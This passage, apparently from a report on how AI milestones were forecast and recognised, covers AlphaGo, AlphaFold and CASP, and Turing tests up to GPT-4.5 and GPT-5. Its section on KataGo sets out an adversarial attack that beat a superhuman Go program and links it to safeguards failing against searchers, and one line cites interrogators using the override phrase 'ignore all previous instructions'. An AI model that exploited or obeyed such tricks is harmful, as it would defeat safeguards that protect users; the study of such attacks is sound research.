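In March, the day before the first game, forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of beating Lee, and those on Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February, so most of the surprise had probably come with the January announcement. Brundage also made a forecast the day before the first game. He took DeepMind's measurements of how AlphaGo's strength grew with computing power, extended them to the longer thinking time of the match, and estimated that AlphaGo would play at roughly Lee's level. He also expected DeepMind to have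 improved the program, so he thought it had "a very good chance" of winning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo as a failure by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and recalled that they had given it a 20% chance of winning. When someone looked up the published odds, which differed, he replied that he had meant only the superforecasters, not everyone on those sites. He may be right, but the surviving figures do not confirm it.

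### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

The research group AI Impacts measures a technological jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrive at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts ten years' worth as a moderate discontinuity and a hundred years' worth as a large one. The investigation covers 38 trends, including chess, where it found no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. It does not cover Go, although the group's list of research projects, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, describes recent Go AI, "adjusted for hardware", as a particularly important case to check.

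Other data allow a rough answer. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board to even out a difference in strength. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that in the 1990s the head start that the best programs needed against strong young players shrank by a little under one stone a year. From 2009 Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS, and one dan is worth about one stone. A jump of ten years, the threshold for a moderate discontinuity, would therefore be about ten stones. The best programs in 2014 were roughly amateur 6 dan, which is only about three stones below a top professional on computer-go.info's conversion. AlphaGo would have had to be about seven stones better than the best humans to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

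By this measure, AlphaGo was a few years ahead of the trend, as Brundage also guessed. The conversion is crude, and it assumes that every stone is equally hard to gain, though the last few may be much harder. Still, it suggests that the ten-year forecasts of 2014 were more cautious than the trend. Several years of progress in a few months still looks like a leap on a chart, and the essay *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* calls AlphaGo "a pretty big leap" after decades of gradual improvement.

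Much of that leap came from computing power. For the Fan Hui match, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, which are well suited to neural networks. Brundage could find no rival that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's largest version had 64 graphics chips. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. That version had an Elo rating of around 2200, while the largest, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, was rated well over 3000.

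This is close to what one would expect from earlier programs. Grace had found that each doubling of computing power added something like 100 Elo points, and going from one graphics chip to 280 is about eight doublings, or 800 points. So AlphaGo was a smaller advance on equal, modest hardware than it looked, and a good part of the jump came from a rich company deciding to spend more on Go than anyone had before.

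One can reasonably object to adjusting for hardware in this way, because the older programs gained less from each successive doubling of hardware, and less still when their work was spread over many separate machines. Nobody ran Crazy Stone on a thousand processors, so we don't know how strong it would have become. If it would have stopped improving, AlphaGo's ability to turn more hardware into better play was itself the advance. Either way, a forecaster who followed only the ratings of programs by hobbyists and small university teams could not have foreseen the jump. Brundage adds that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, with the same methods and the hardware of that time, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

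### How to beat a superhuman program

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which played far above human level. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, came five years after all questions about computers and Go had seemed settled.

They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned by playing against fixed versions of KataGo. It could not see inside KataGo's network, but it could submit any position and get the network's output. When it searched ahead, it used that output instead of its own network's to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

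A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These wins were close to a technicality, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games once the team barred KataGo from passing too early.

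They then trained a new adversary against the corrected KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found a more serious weakness. It draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and often this estimate collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

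| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the corrected KataGo and the last two for the original. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 positions per move. At ten million, it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer.

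The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating scale can represent a circle like this. Grace's argument for 2017 assumes there is no such circle, because it infers how one program would do against Ke Jie from how it did against another program. The assumption is probably harmless in her case, because AlphaGo had also beaten Ke Jie and many other professionals directly.

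People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He could win even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have used the method against four more leading programs. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those four, so the method worked better for people who understood it than for the program that discovered it. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo by then, and nobody outside the company could try the method on it. But Wang and colleagues describe a separate attack on a replica of its successor, AlphaZero, that won 90% of games when the replica played without search and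 65% when it used a modest amount of search.

Beating the best humans is therefore a different milestone from being reliable against every opponent, but in 2017 people credited computers with both. KataGo would have beaten any professional who played normally, but a person who knew the trick could have beaten it. As far as the researchers know, nobody discovered this in the three years that enthusiasts and professionals had been practicing with it. Ordinary games, however many, test a program only against the ways opponents usually play. This matters more for safeguards than for dangerous abilities, because a filter that stops nearly everybody can still fail against someone who looks for a gap, while a model that can help make a weapon nine times out of ten is already dangerous.

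Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. In May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched just 32 positions per move. The researchers then increased the adversary's training by about half. Using a variation of the same trick, it won 47% of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. Each win took more computation than before, and the researchers thought that far more training against the trick might make KataGo require too much computation to exploit.

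## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold, 2018–2020

In 2016, DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. On 30 November 2020, the organizers of the field's main contest announced that the second version, AlphaFold2, had largely solved the problem for single proteins. Most specialists at that week's conference seem to have agreed, though hardly any had expected the result so soon. Experts can evidently recognize a milestone within days even when they did not foresee it.

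### A contest with sealed answers

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids that fold into particular three-dimensional shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take years. When the biochemist Christian Anfinsen accepted a Nobel Prize in 1972, he argued that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence.

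In the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid progress that disappeared when others tried the methods on new proteins. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning the predictors already knew the answers. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) to rule this out.

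Every two years, laboratories give CASP the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just determined but not published, or are about to determine. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predicted structures, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, knowing each team only by a number. The organizers publish every prediction and hold a conference at the end of the year. The 2020 round drew 97 research groups from 19 countries, according to the organizers' overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

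The main score is the global distance test (GDT). The assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct position. They calculate the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and average the four. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the width of a small atom.) If a prediction places 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is (60 + 85 + 95 + 100)/4 = 85. A random prediction scores about 20. A score of 50 usually means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too.

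### The 2018 round

According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the best median score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 by 2002, then stalled. Programs did well only when they could copy the known structure of a related protein.

A protein's evolutionary relatives offer clues to its shape. Related proteins have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. If two amino acids tend to change together from one relative to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein. Researchers had pursued this idea since the 1990s, but from 2000 to 2014 only about 20% of the contacts that programs predicted most confidently were correct. Better statistical methods raised the figure to almost 50% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to about 70% in 2018. AlphaFold first entered CASP that year. It used a neural network to estimate the distances between amino acids,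 and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them.

AlphaFold came first in 2018, but it had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. On the hardest targets, the top scores rose from around 40 in 2016 to over 60. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed, measured the progress against the average gain over the previous few rounds. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), he calculated that the runner-up had advanced by about one round's worth and AlphaFold by about 1.8, or roughly "two CASPs in one". He also wrote that an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016 had produced few if any headlines, and attributed the difference partly to DeepMind's publicity.

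Other specialists were similarly impressed but measured. Abriata, Tamo and Dal Peraro (2019), who assessed the hard targets, described a "sizable improvement" that built on earlier rounds in *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*. The organizers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), went further in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. They considered predicting the overall fold "essentially solved" for single proteins with enough known relatives, but thought that predictions were still much less accurate than X-ray structures. They expected "further progress" in 2020 but gave no figure.

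AlQuraishi's post came closest to a forecast. He wrote that if the faster trend continued, the average score on hard targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, in 2022. But he saw "no real reason to believe that it will" without new ideas, and suspected that people had left the 2018 conference too optimistic. AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 87 on the hardest targets in 2020, one round earlier than even his conditional forecast.

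When people on Twitter later credited AlQuraishi with predicting AlphaFold2's result, he replied, "I most certainly had not!" In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he recalls that in 2018 he had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. He hadn't written this down, but hindsight bias would more likely have moved the remembered date toward 2020 than away from it. He might also have said that such accuracy was impossible without simulating the physics. CASP's organizers had assumed much the same since 2008, when they added a category for methods that refine a rough prediction. Many of these methods were based on physics. In 2020, no refined prediction came close to the accuracy of what AlphaFold2 produced directly.

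The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted", but he said so afterwards, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field beforehand. A crude extrapolation would have been more accurate than the predictions he described. The score on the hardest targets rose by a little over 20 points in 2018, and adding the same gain again gives a forecast of just over 80 for 2020. The best predictions that year scored about 85. But this extrapolation relies on a single jump after more than a decade of very slow progress, whereas David Levy had nearly twenty years of ratings to support his chess forecast.

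### Group 427

For the 2020 round, DeepMind replaced AlphaFold's two stages with a single network trained end to end, from sequences to atomic positions. The network repeatedly selects which related sequences to use and revises its estimate of the protein's shape.

The assessors noticed the results months before the announcement. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said of the team they knew as group 427, "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, could test for cheating with a protein from a microbe's cell membrane. His laboratory had collected X-ray data on the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody had an answer to leak. X-ray measurements capture only part of the information needed, and researchers can supply the rest from a model of the protein,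 but only if the model is already nearly right. The organizers made the protein a target, and Lupas used group 427's prediction to find the structure "in half an hour", he told *Nature* in a report that Scientific American reprinted as *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

AlphaFold2's median score over all targets was 92.4, and it scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets. On moderately difficult proteins it scored around 90, compared with about 75 for the next best team, and on the hardest it usually scored above 80 where the next best prediction was below 60. By AlQuraishi's count, it had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. He had heard in advance that DeepMind would declare the problem solved and had assumed a median of about 80, which would already have impressed him. The organizers found that year's proteins harder than those of the previous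 few rounds, though AlQuraishi had worried that they might have been easy.

Only five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three were for proteins that form part of a larger complex, where each protein's shape depends on neighbors the program was not given. Laboratories had determined the other two structures by nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that often suits floppy proteins. A later analysis found that in one of these two cases the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the experimenters' own structure did, so some of the remaining error was in the experimental structure.

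### Where the mark of 90 came from

News reports that day described scores above 90 as equal to experiment. CASP's press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020) explained that above this mark the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in the experiments. The organizers later added that in earlier rounds, the best scores on the easiest proteins had leveled off at about 90, which they took to be roughly the limit that experimental error allows. This argument is a little weak, since faults in the older programs might have caused the plateau, and AlphaFold2 scored about 95 on the easiest proteins.

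The mark seems to have been an understanding among specialists rather than a published criterion. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), attributes it to Moult and says that researchers "informally" considered a score of around 90 competitive with experiment. When the organizers explained the scale in 2019, they gave 50 as the mark for a correct fold and about 75 for many correct details, but no figure for matching an experiment. On the day of the announcement, the structural biologist Frank von Delft asked in the mailing-list thread *alpha-Fold 2* (2020), "Who is it that does the considering for us?" He was delighted that the predictions could help solve crystal structures, but thought "on par" was a big claim.

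Lupas and colleagues put experimental accuracy at a score of 95, as did AlQuraishi. AlphaFold2's median was 92.4, so more than half of its predictions fell short of 95. Yet they all accepted the result. They had seen how far ahead of the other entrants AlphaFold2 was, and the prediction that solved Lupas's crystal structure had scored only about 80. CASP's participants had agreed in advance on the proteins, the rules and the scoring, but apparently not on what score would count as success, and AlphaFold2's lead was large enough that they didn't need to. A developer testing for a dangerous capability can't count on such a clear result.

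### What "solved" left out

Moult said, "In some sense the problem is solved." AlQuraishi agreed, but half wished that nobody had used the word "solved". He pointed out that people use "protein folding" for several problems, including predicting the shape of one protein, predicting how several fit together, finding the alternative shapes a protein can take, and explaining how the chain folds. He thought AlphaFold2 had solved only the first, and only with the help of related sequences.

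Critics objected that proteins fold without using the sequences of related proteins, so a true solution to structure prediction should not need those sequences either. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that AlphaFold2's accuracy on the hardest targets no longer depended on how many related sequences were available. DeepMind's larger tests found some dependence when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, but many of those predictions were still very accurate, including some made from a single sequence.

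Predicting a protein's final shape also does not explain how the chain folds into it. The demand for an explanation comes partly from a late-1960s calculation by Cyrus Levinthal, who estimated that a typical protein has about 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes. According to this argument, a protein could never try them all, so it must follow a special path, which a solution ought to describe. The organizers consider the argument mistaken, because the energy of the chain falls as it folds and guides it toward the final shape. They also note that scientists have designed many new proteins that fold properly without designing a path for them. This removes one reason to think that prediction requires knowing the path, but it doesn't explain what the path is. AlQuraishi thought that explaining the folding process might still take 5 years or 100.

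A related worry was that nobody knew what the network had learned. The organizers argued that it must have generalized, because at this level of accuracy there are vastly more possible arrangements of atoms than known structures to copy. However, they acknowledged that it had not learned the forces between atoms in a physicist's sense. For example, AlphaFold2 correctly shaped the pockets that hold zinc atoms in two proteins, although its calculation included no zinc.

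AlQuraishi argued in 2020 that, apart from the folding process and possibly the alternative shapes, the remaining problems were now engineering problems, hard but of a kind that experts knew how to approach. He was largely right about complexes of several proteins, where accuracy rose sharply in the 2022 round as teams adapted AlphaFold's methods. Progress then slowed, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, their overview of the 2024 round. Antibodies attached to their targets remained difficult, and even a team singled out in the overview for its success scored poorly on three of eight such complexes. AlphaFold3, DeepMind's next version, was only slightly better than AlphaFold2 at complexes. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold2 generated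 a very large number of candidate structures.

In 2024, teams still mostly could not predict proteins' alternative shapes. Of ten targets with more than one distinct shape, they predicted a previously unknown shape accurately for only one. There is less evidence about mutations. In 2018, AlQuraishi thought that predicting the structures of mutated proteins might be 20 years away, because the methods described a family of proteins rather than an individual one. In 2022, several teams correctly predicted a large rearrangement caused by a single mutation, but one case does not show that they could do so reliably.

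Scores for single proteins barely rose between 2020 and 2024. The organizers think that predictions for most of these proteins already match experimental results as closely as experimental error allows. The contest has reached *saturation* on these proteins, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish the best programs from one another.

### Why agreement came quickly

Researchers in the field already trusted CASP. DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, could not have looked up their structures and did not score its own predictions. AlQuraishi had written after the 2018 round that its results "would not have been nearly as convincing" outside CASP.

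An episode earlier in 2020 suggests how much the sealed answers mattered. The CASP community pooled its predictions for ten coronavirus proteins whose structures nobody knew, and used programs that estimate accuracy to pick out the best. The programs disagreed. When experimenters later determined two of the structures, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one program had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Methods based on consensus probably marked AlphaFold's predictions down because they were so unlike the others. The specialists had excellent predictions but did not recognize them until they could compare them with experimental results.

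People also didn't have to understand AlphaFold2 to accept its results. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's conference talk "barely resembled a methods talk", but still concluded that the problem was solved. People can likewise trust a computer-checked mathematical proof without knowing how anyone found it. AlQuraishi noticed that the specialists whose own research AlphaFold2 had partly made obsolete were the most united in accepting it, while opinion on Twitter became more mixed the further people's fields were from structure prediction. These specialists knew best how hard it was to cheat in the contest.

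The assessors saw the demonstration by August 2020, disclosure came on 30 November, and acceptance followed within days. The crossing date is much less certain. AlphaFold could not match experiments in the summer of 2018 and AlphaFold2 could in the summer of 2020, but a contest held every two years cannot narrow the date further. DeepMind could test its program privately on known structures kept out of the training data, so it may have known long before the assessors did. The only public clue from between the contests is the prediction DeepMind released in early 2020 for a coronavirus protein called ORF3a. It closely matched the structure that a laboratory published in June, but outsiders had no reliable way to check it before then.

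## Conversation: from ELIZA to GPT-4.5

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a computer could pass for a person in written conversation. People have claimed more than once that a machine passed. The best evidence came in 2025, when interrogators picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Still, nobody can name a date when experts agreed that a machine had passed, partly because they have never agreed on what passing requires.

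### What Turing proposed

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to prevent one. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, and whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The pass mark is therefore however often men succeed in passing for women, which somebody has to measure. (The paper is unclear about whether the machine should imitate a woman or simply a human. Most later testers have chosen a human.)

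The famous numbers come from a separate passage, in which Turing forecast what computers would be able to demonstrate. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also made a prediction about acceptance, that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

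In 1952 Turing described a different version of his test on BBC radio, with a jury questioning one contestant at a time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that he said the jury should not be experts on machines, and that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed.

The Loebner Prize, a later contest held from 1991 to 2019, set its own rules and varied the length of conversations from 5 to 25 minutes. It gave a bronze medal to the best program entered and offered silver to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-way game. Gold also required a robot body, on the theory that thinking requires a body. No program won silver or gold.

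### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA in 1966. The program played a psychotherapist by matching key words in what people typed to stock replies. Some users believed it understood them and asked to be alone with it. Alan Kay, a computer scientist who knew Weizenbaum, recalls in *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM) how shocked Weizenbaum was that a short exposure to such a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

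ELIZA did not pass Turing's test, and Weizenbaum objected when people treated it as a candidate. Its users knew they were typing to a computer, but they overestimated how much it understood, a mistake now called the "ELIZA effect".

The first widely reported pass of the Turing test was a false alarm. On 7 June 2014, the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading ran a contest at the Royal Society in London. Each of the 30 judges took part in five rounds of five minutes, typing to a person and a program at the same time. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced ten of them that it was human. The next day, the university announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed "for the very first time", because it had fooled more than 30% of the judges.

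Critics, including a computing professor at Imperial College London, objected at once. One complaint was that the organizers had inverted the 70% figure in Turing's forecast and used it as the pass mark. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) listed another objection, that making the character a foreign teenager was a way of masking odd replies. Vladimir Veselov, who created the program, had made a similar point in its favor, explaining that the boy's age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

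The result was also statistically weak. Nine judges would have been exactly 30%, so a single vote put the program above that mark. A program that fools a quarter of people in the long run will fool at least ten out of thirty about one time in five, and having five programs in the contest made a lucky result more likely. A 30% threshold also excludes little. When researchers later put ELIZA into a three-way test, paid online participants chose it over a real person in 27% of games.

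So even if one accepts the organizers' reading of Turing, the contest could hardly distinguish Eugene Goostman from a program written half a century earlier. In *chattbot eugene passes turing test*, the science writer Mols (2014) agreed with most of the criticism and thought the test itself was outdated. He quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's complaint that it was "too much Disney and too little science."

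### LaMDA and ChatGPT

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He had been talking to it for months as part of his job, testing whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. Google replied that it had reviewed his evidence and that the evidence did not support his claim. It dismissed him in July.

This was not a Turing test either, since Lemoine knew he was talking to a machine. Few researchers took his claim of sentience seriously, but it was still evidence that Google had a program that could hold a long, fluent conversation about almost anything. Outsiders could not use LaMDA freely, and the argument over whether it had feelings drew attention away from this better-supported conclusion.

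Five months later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that anybody could try. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations.

OpenAI had low expectations for ChatGPT. Co-founder Greg Brockman told *Forbes* that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That autumn the company had decided to shelve the chatbot in favor of specialized ones, and it reversed the decision only when those failed to catch on with its own staff. Brockman also said that early testers hadn't known what to ask it. The team expected more excitement about its next model, GPT-4, according to Business Insider, and employees later put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers.

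ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days, according to Altman in IT World Canada, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* reports 100 million monthly users by January 2023. With AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the developer knew what it had achieved before anyone else did. OpenAI had already watched people use ChatGPT, but it learned from the public that the program mattered. Inside knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer will recognize a milestone when that depends on how people respond to a system rather than on whether it can win a game.

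Some people now regarded the Turing test as settled or irrelevant, though hardly anyone had run it. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review comparing brains with neural networks, remarks in passing that ChatGPT and LaMDA "appear to have either passed or sidestepped the Turing test". It adds that answering too fast and making too few mistakes might still reveal ChatGPT as a machine.

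### Testing language models one at a time

The biggest early trial was "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. That is below Turing's 70%, but the chats lasted two minutes instead of five, and players had no human alongside the bot for comparison.

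Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began more careful experiments the same year. In the first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators also spoke to one partner at a time. With the best set of instructions, GPT-4 convinced them it was human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. In a second study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), interrogators had five minutes. They judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time over 100 games, and ELIZA 22%.

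The title of that second paper is too strong, because interrogators judged real people to be human significantly more often than they did GPT-4. When an interrogator talks to a single partner, a perfect imitation would score whatever real people score, which depends on how suspicious the interrogators are and need not be 50%. Putting a human and a machine side by side removes this problem. The interrogator must choose one of them as the human, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person will win half the time.

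### The three-way test of 2025

Jones and Bergen ran the side-by-side version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They posted the results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them, with an extra experiment, in May 2026. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes 1,023 games. In each, an interrogator exchanged messages with two partners on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The typical game had only eight messages.

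The models received one of two prompts. The short one told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. It also supplied background such as recent news. The longer one added a persona, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention.

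| Program | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than the people it competed against in both groups. The evidence that Meta's LLaMa passed is weaker. The researchers counted a program as passing if its score was not significantly below 50%, a standard almost any program could meet if the sample were small enough. Undergraduates chose LLaMa in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%.

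With only a short prompt and no persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Somebody who had tried only that prompt would have wrongly concluded that one of the most advanced models was about as convincing as a program from the 1960s. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out how to do it.

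Interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of what people and machines are like, so a program can seem more human than a real person does. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, while 61% included small talk. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen concede that the real people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introvert who used slang.

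Judging by these results, Turing's first forecast was about 25 years too early. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time with the persona, far below his 70%, and 64% of the time without it. His 1952 remark was too cautious by at least 25 years, if he meant a test like this one. It is harder to say when a program could first have passed. Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024, so if its result counts as a pass, a program capable of passing was publicly available eight months before anyone reported a pass, and probably others were too.

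### Longer games and other judges

Critics noted that five minutes split between two partners is not long. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 396 fifteen-minute games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant, and it is unclear whether the extra time or the different model explains the drop from GPT-4.5's 73%.

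Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They set no time limit, and they also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, because Turing had proposed comparing the machine's success rate with the man's. Interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 trials, so the men succeeded 57% of the time. In the game with a machine, interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 trials.

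The paper concludes that claims of a pass are premature, and suggests that short time limits may explain them. Its data give this little support. Games against the machine averaged 14 minutes, but after the analysis controlled for which game people were playing, a game's length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The choice of model and prompt seems a more likely explanation. The study tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and the prompt told it to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. GPT-4o also failed badly in Jones and Bergen's test, where it had no persona. As for the pass mark, GPT-4.5's 73% is well above the 57% that the Canterbury men achieved, but the figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

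*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), a Finnish study, tested whether the result depended on English. The researchers preregistered a prediction that judges would identify the machine, because models see much less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They had a model write the persona prompt so that their own skill wouldn't affect the result. In May 2026, 36 judges played games of 30 to 100 minutes against ChatGPT 5.2. At the end, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

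The judges had often taken colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they cited it. The games were long but had only about five questions each, and the program was told the length of the human's answer so that it could match it. With 36 judges, the study could also have missed a moderate ability to tell the program from the human. Still, the authors had predicted that the program would fail, and the results did not show that it did.

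Passing as human seems to be harder in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges were correct about 73% of the time. No one running these experiments has set out to recruit AI experts as interrogators. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, did no better than the rest, but they compared only amateurs. Their most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, so a trained judge might well do better.

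### Why hardly anyone celebrated

In November 2025 the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, that GPT-4.5's passing the Turing test "barely made the news". Nobody seems to have counted the coverage, but there was surely much less than for Deep Blue or AlphaGo.

Familiarity with fluent chatbots may explain why people weren't excited by the result, but it doesn't show that they already understood what chatbots could do. The timing fits, since ChatGPT had been public for more than two years by March 2025 and a formal experiment showed its users little that felt new. Yet the Finnish judges came from a group in which 83% used language models at least monthly, and many of them still assumed that a machine couldn't write casual Finnish.

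Béchard prefers another explanation, that people moved the standard. He imagines going back to the 1990s with today's systems and finding that most people would call them humanlike, or worse, reach for their weapons. This is the AI effect again, and some of what followed looks like it. Wellyanto and colleagues, for instance, open by noting that models now do well at Turing's game and propose a harder one, in which the machine has to pass for a particular person in front of that person's friends. (Their system, imitating one of the authors, beat the real author in 7 of 20 rounds, too few to tell from chance.)

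But proposing a harder test does not necessarily mean rejecting the old one. Evidence that people changed the standard would be someone who accepted the Turing test beforehand and rejected it once a machine had passed, much as Douglas Hofstadter openly changed his mind about chess. Béchard gives a thought experiment rather than such an example.

There is much better evidence that the test had lost its standing before any language model passed it. For decades, the Loebner Prize had gone to chatbots that few researchers took seriously. Dennett's jibe and Mols's verdict that the test was outdated were both in print by 2014. Journalists had also already reported that Eugene Goostman was the first computer to pass the test, so readers who saw the same claim about a computer in 2025 could remember reading it before.

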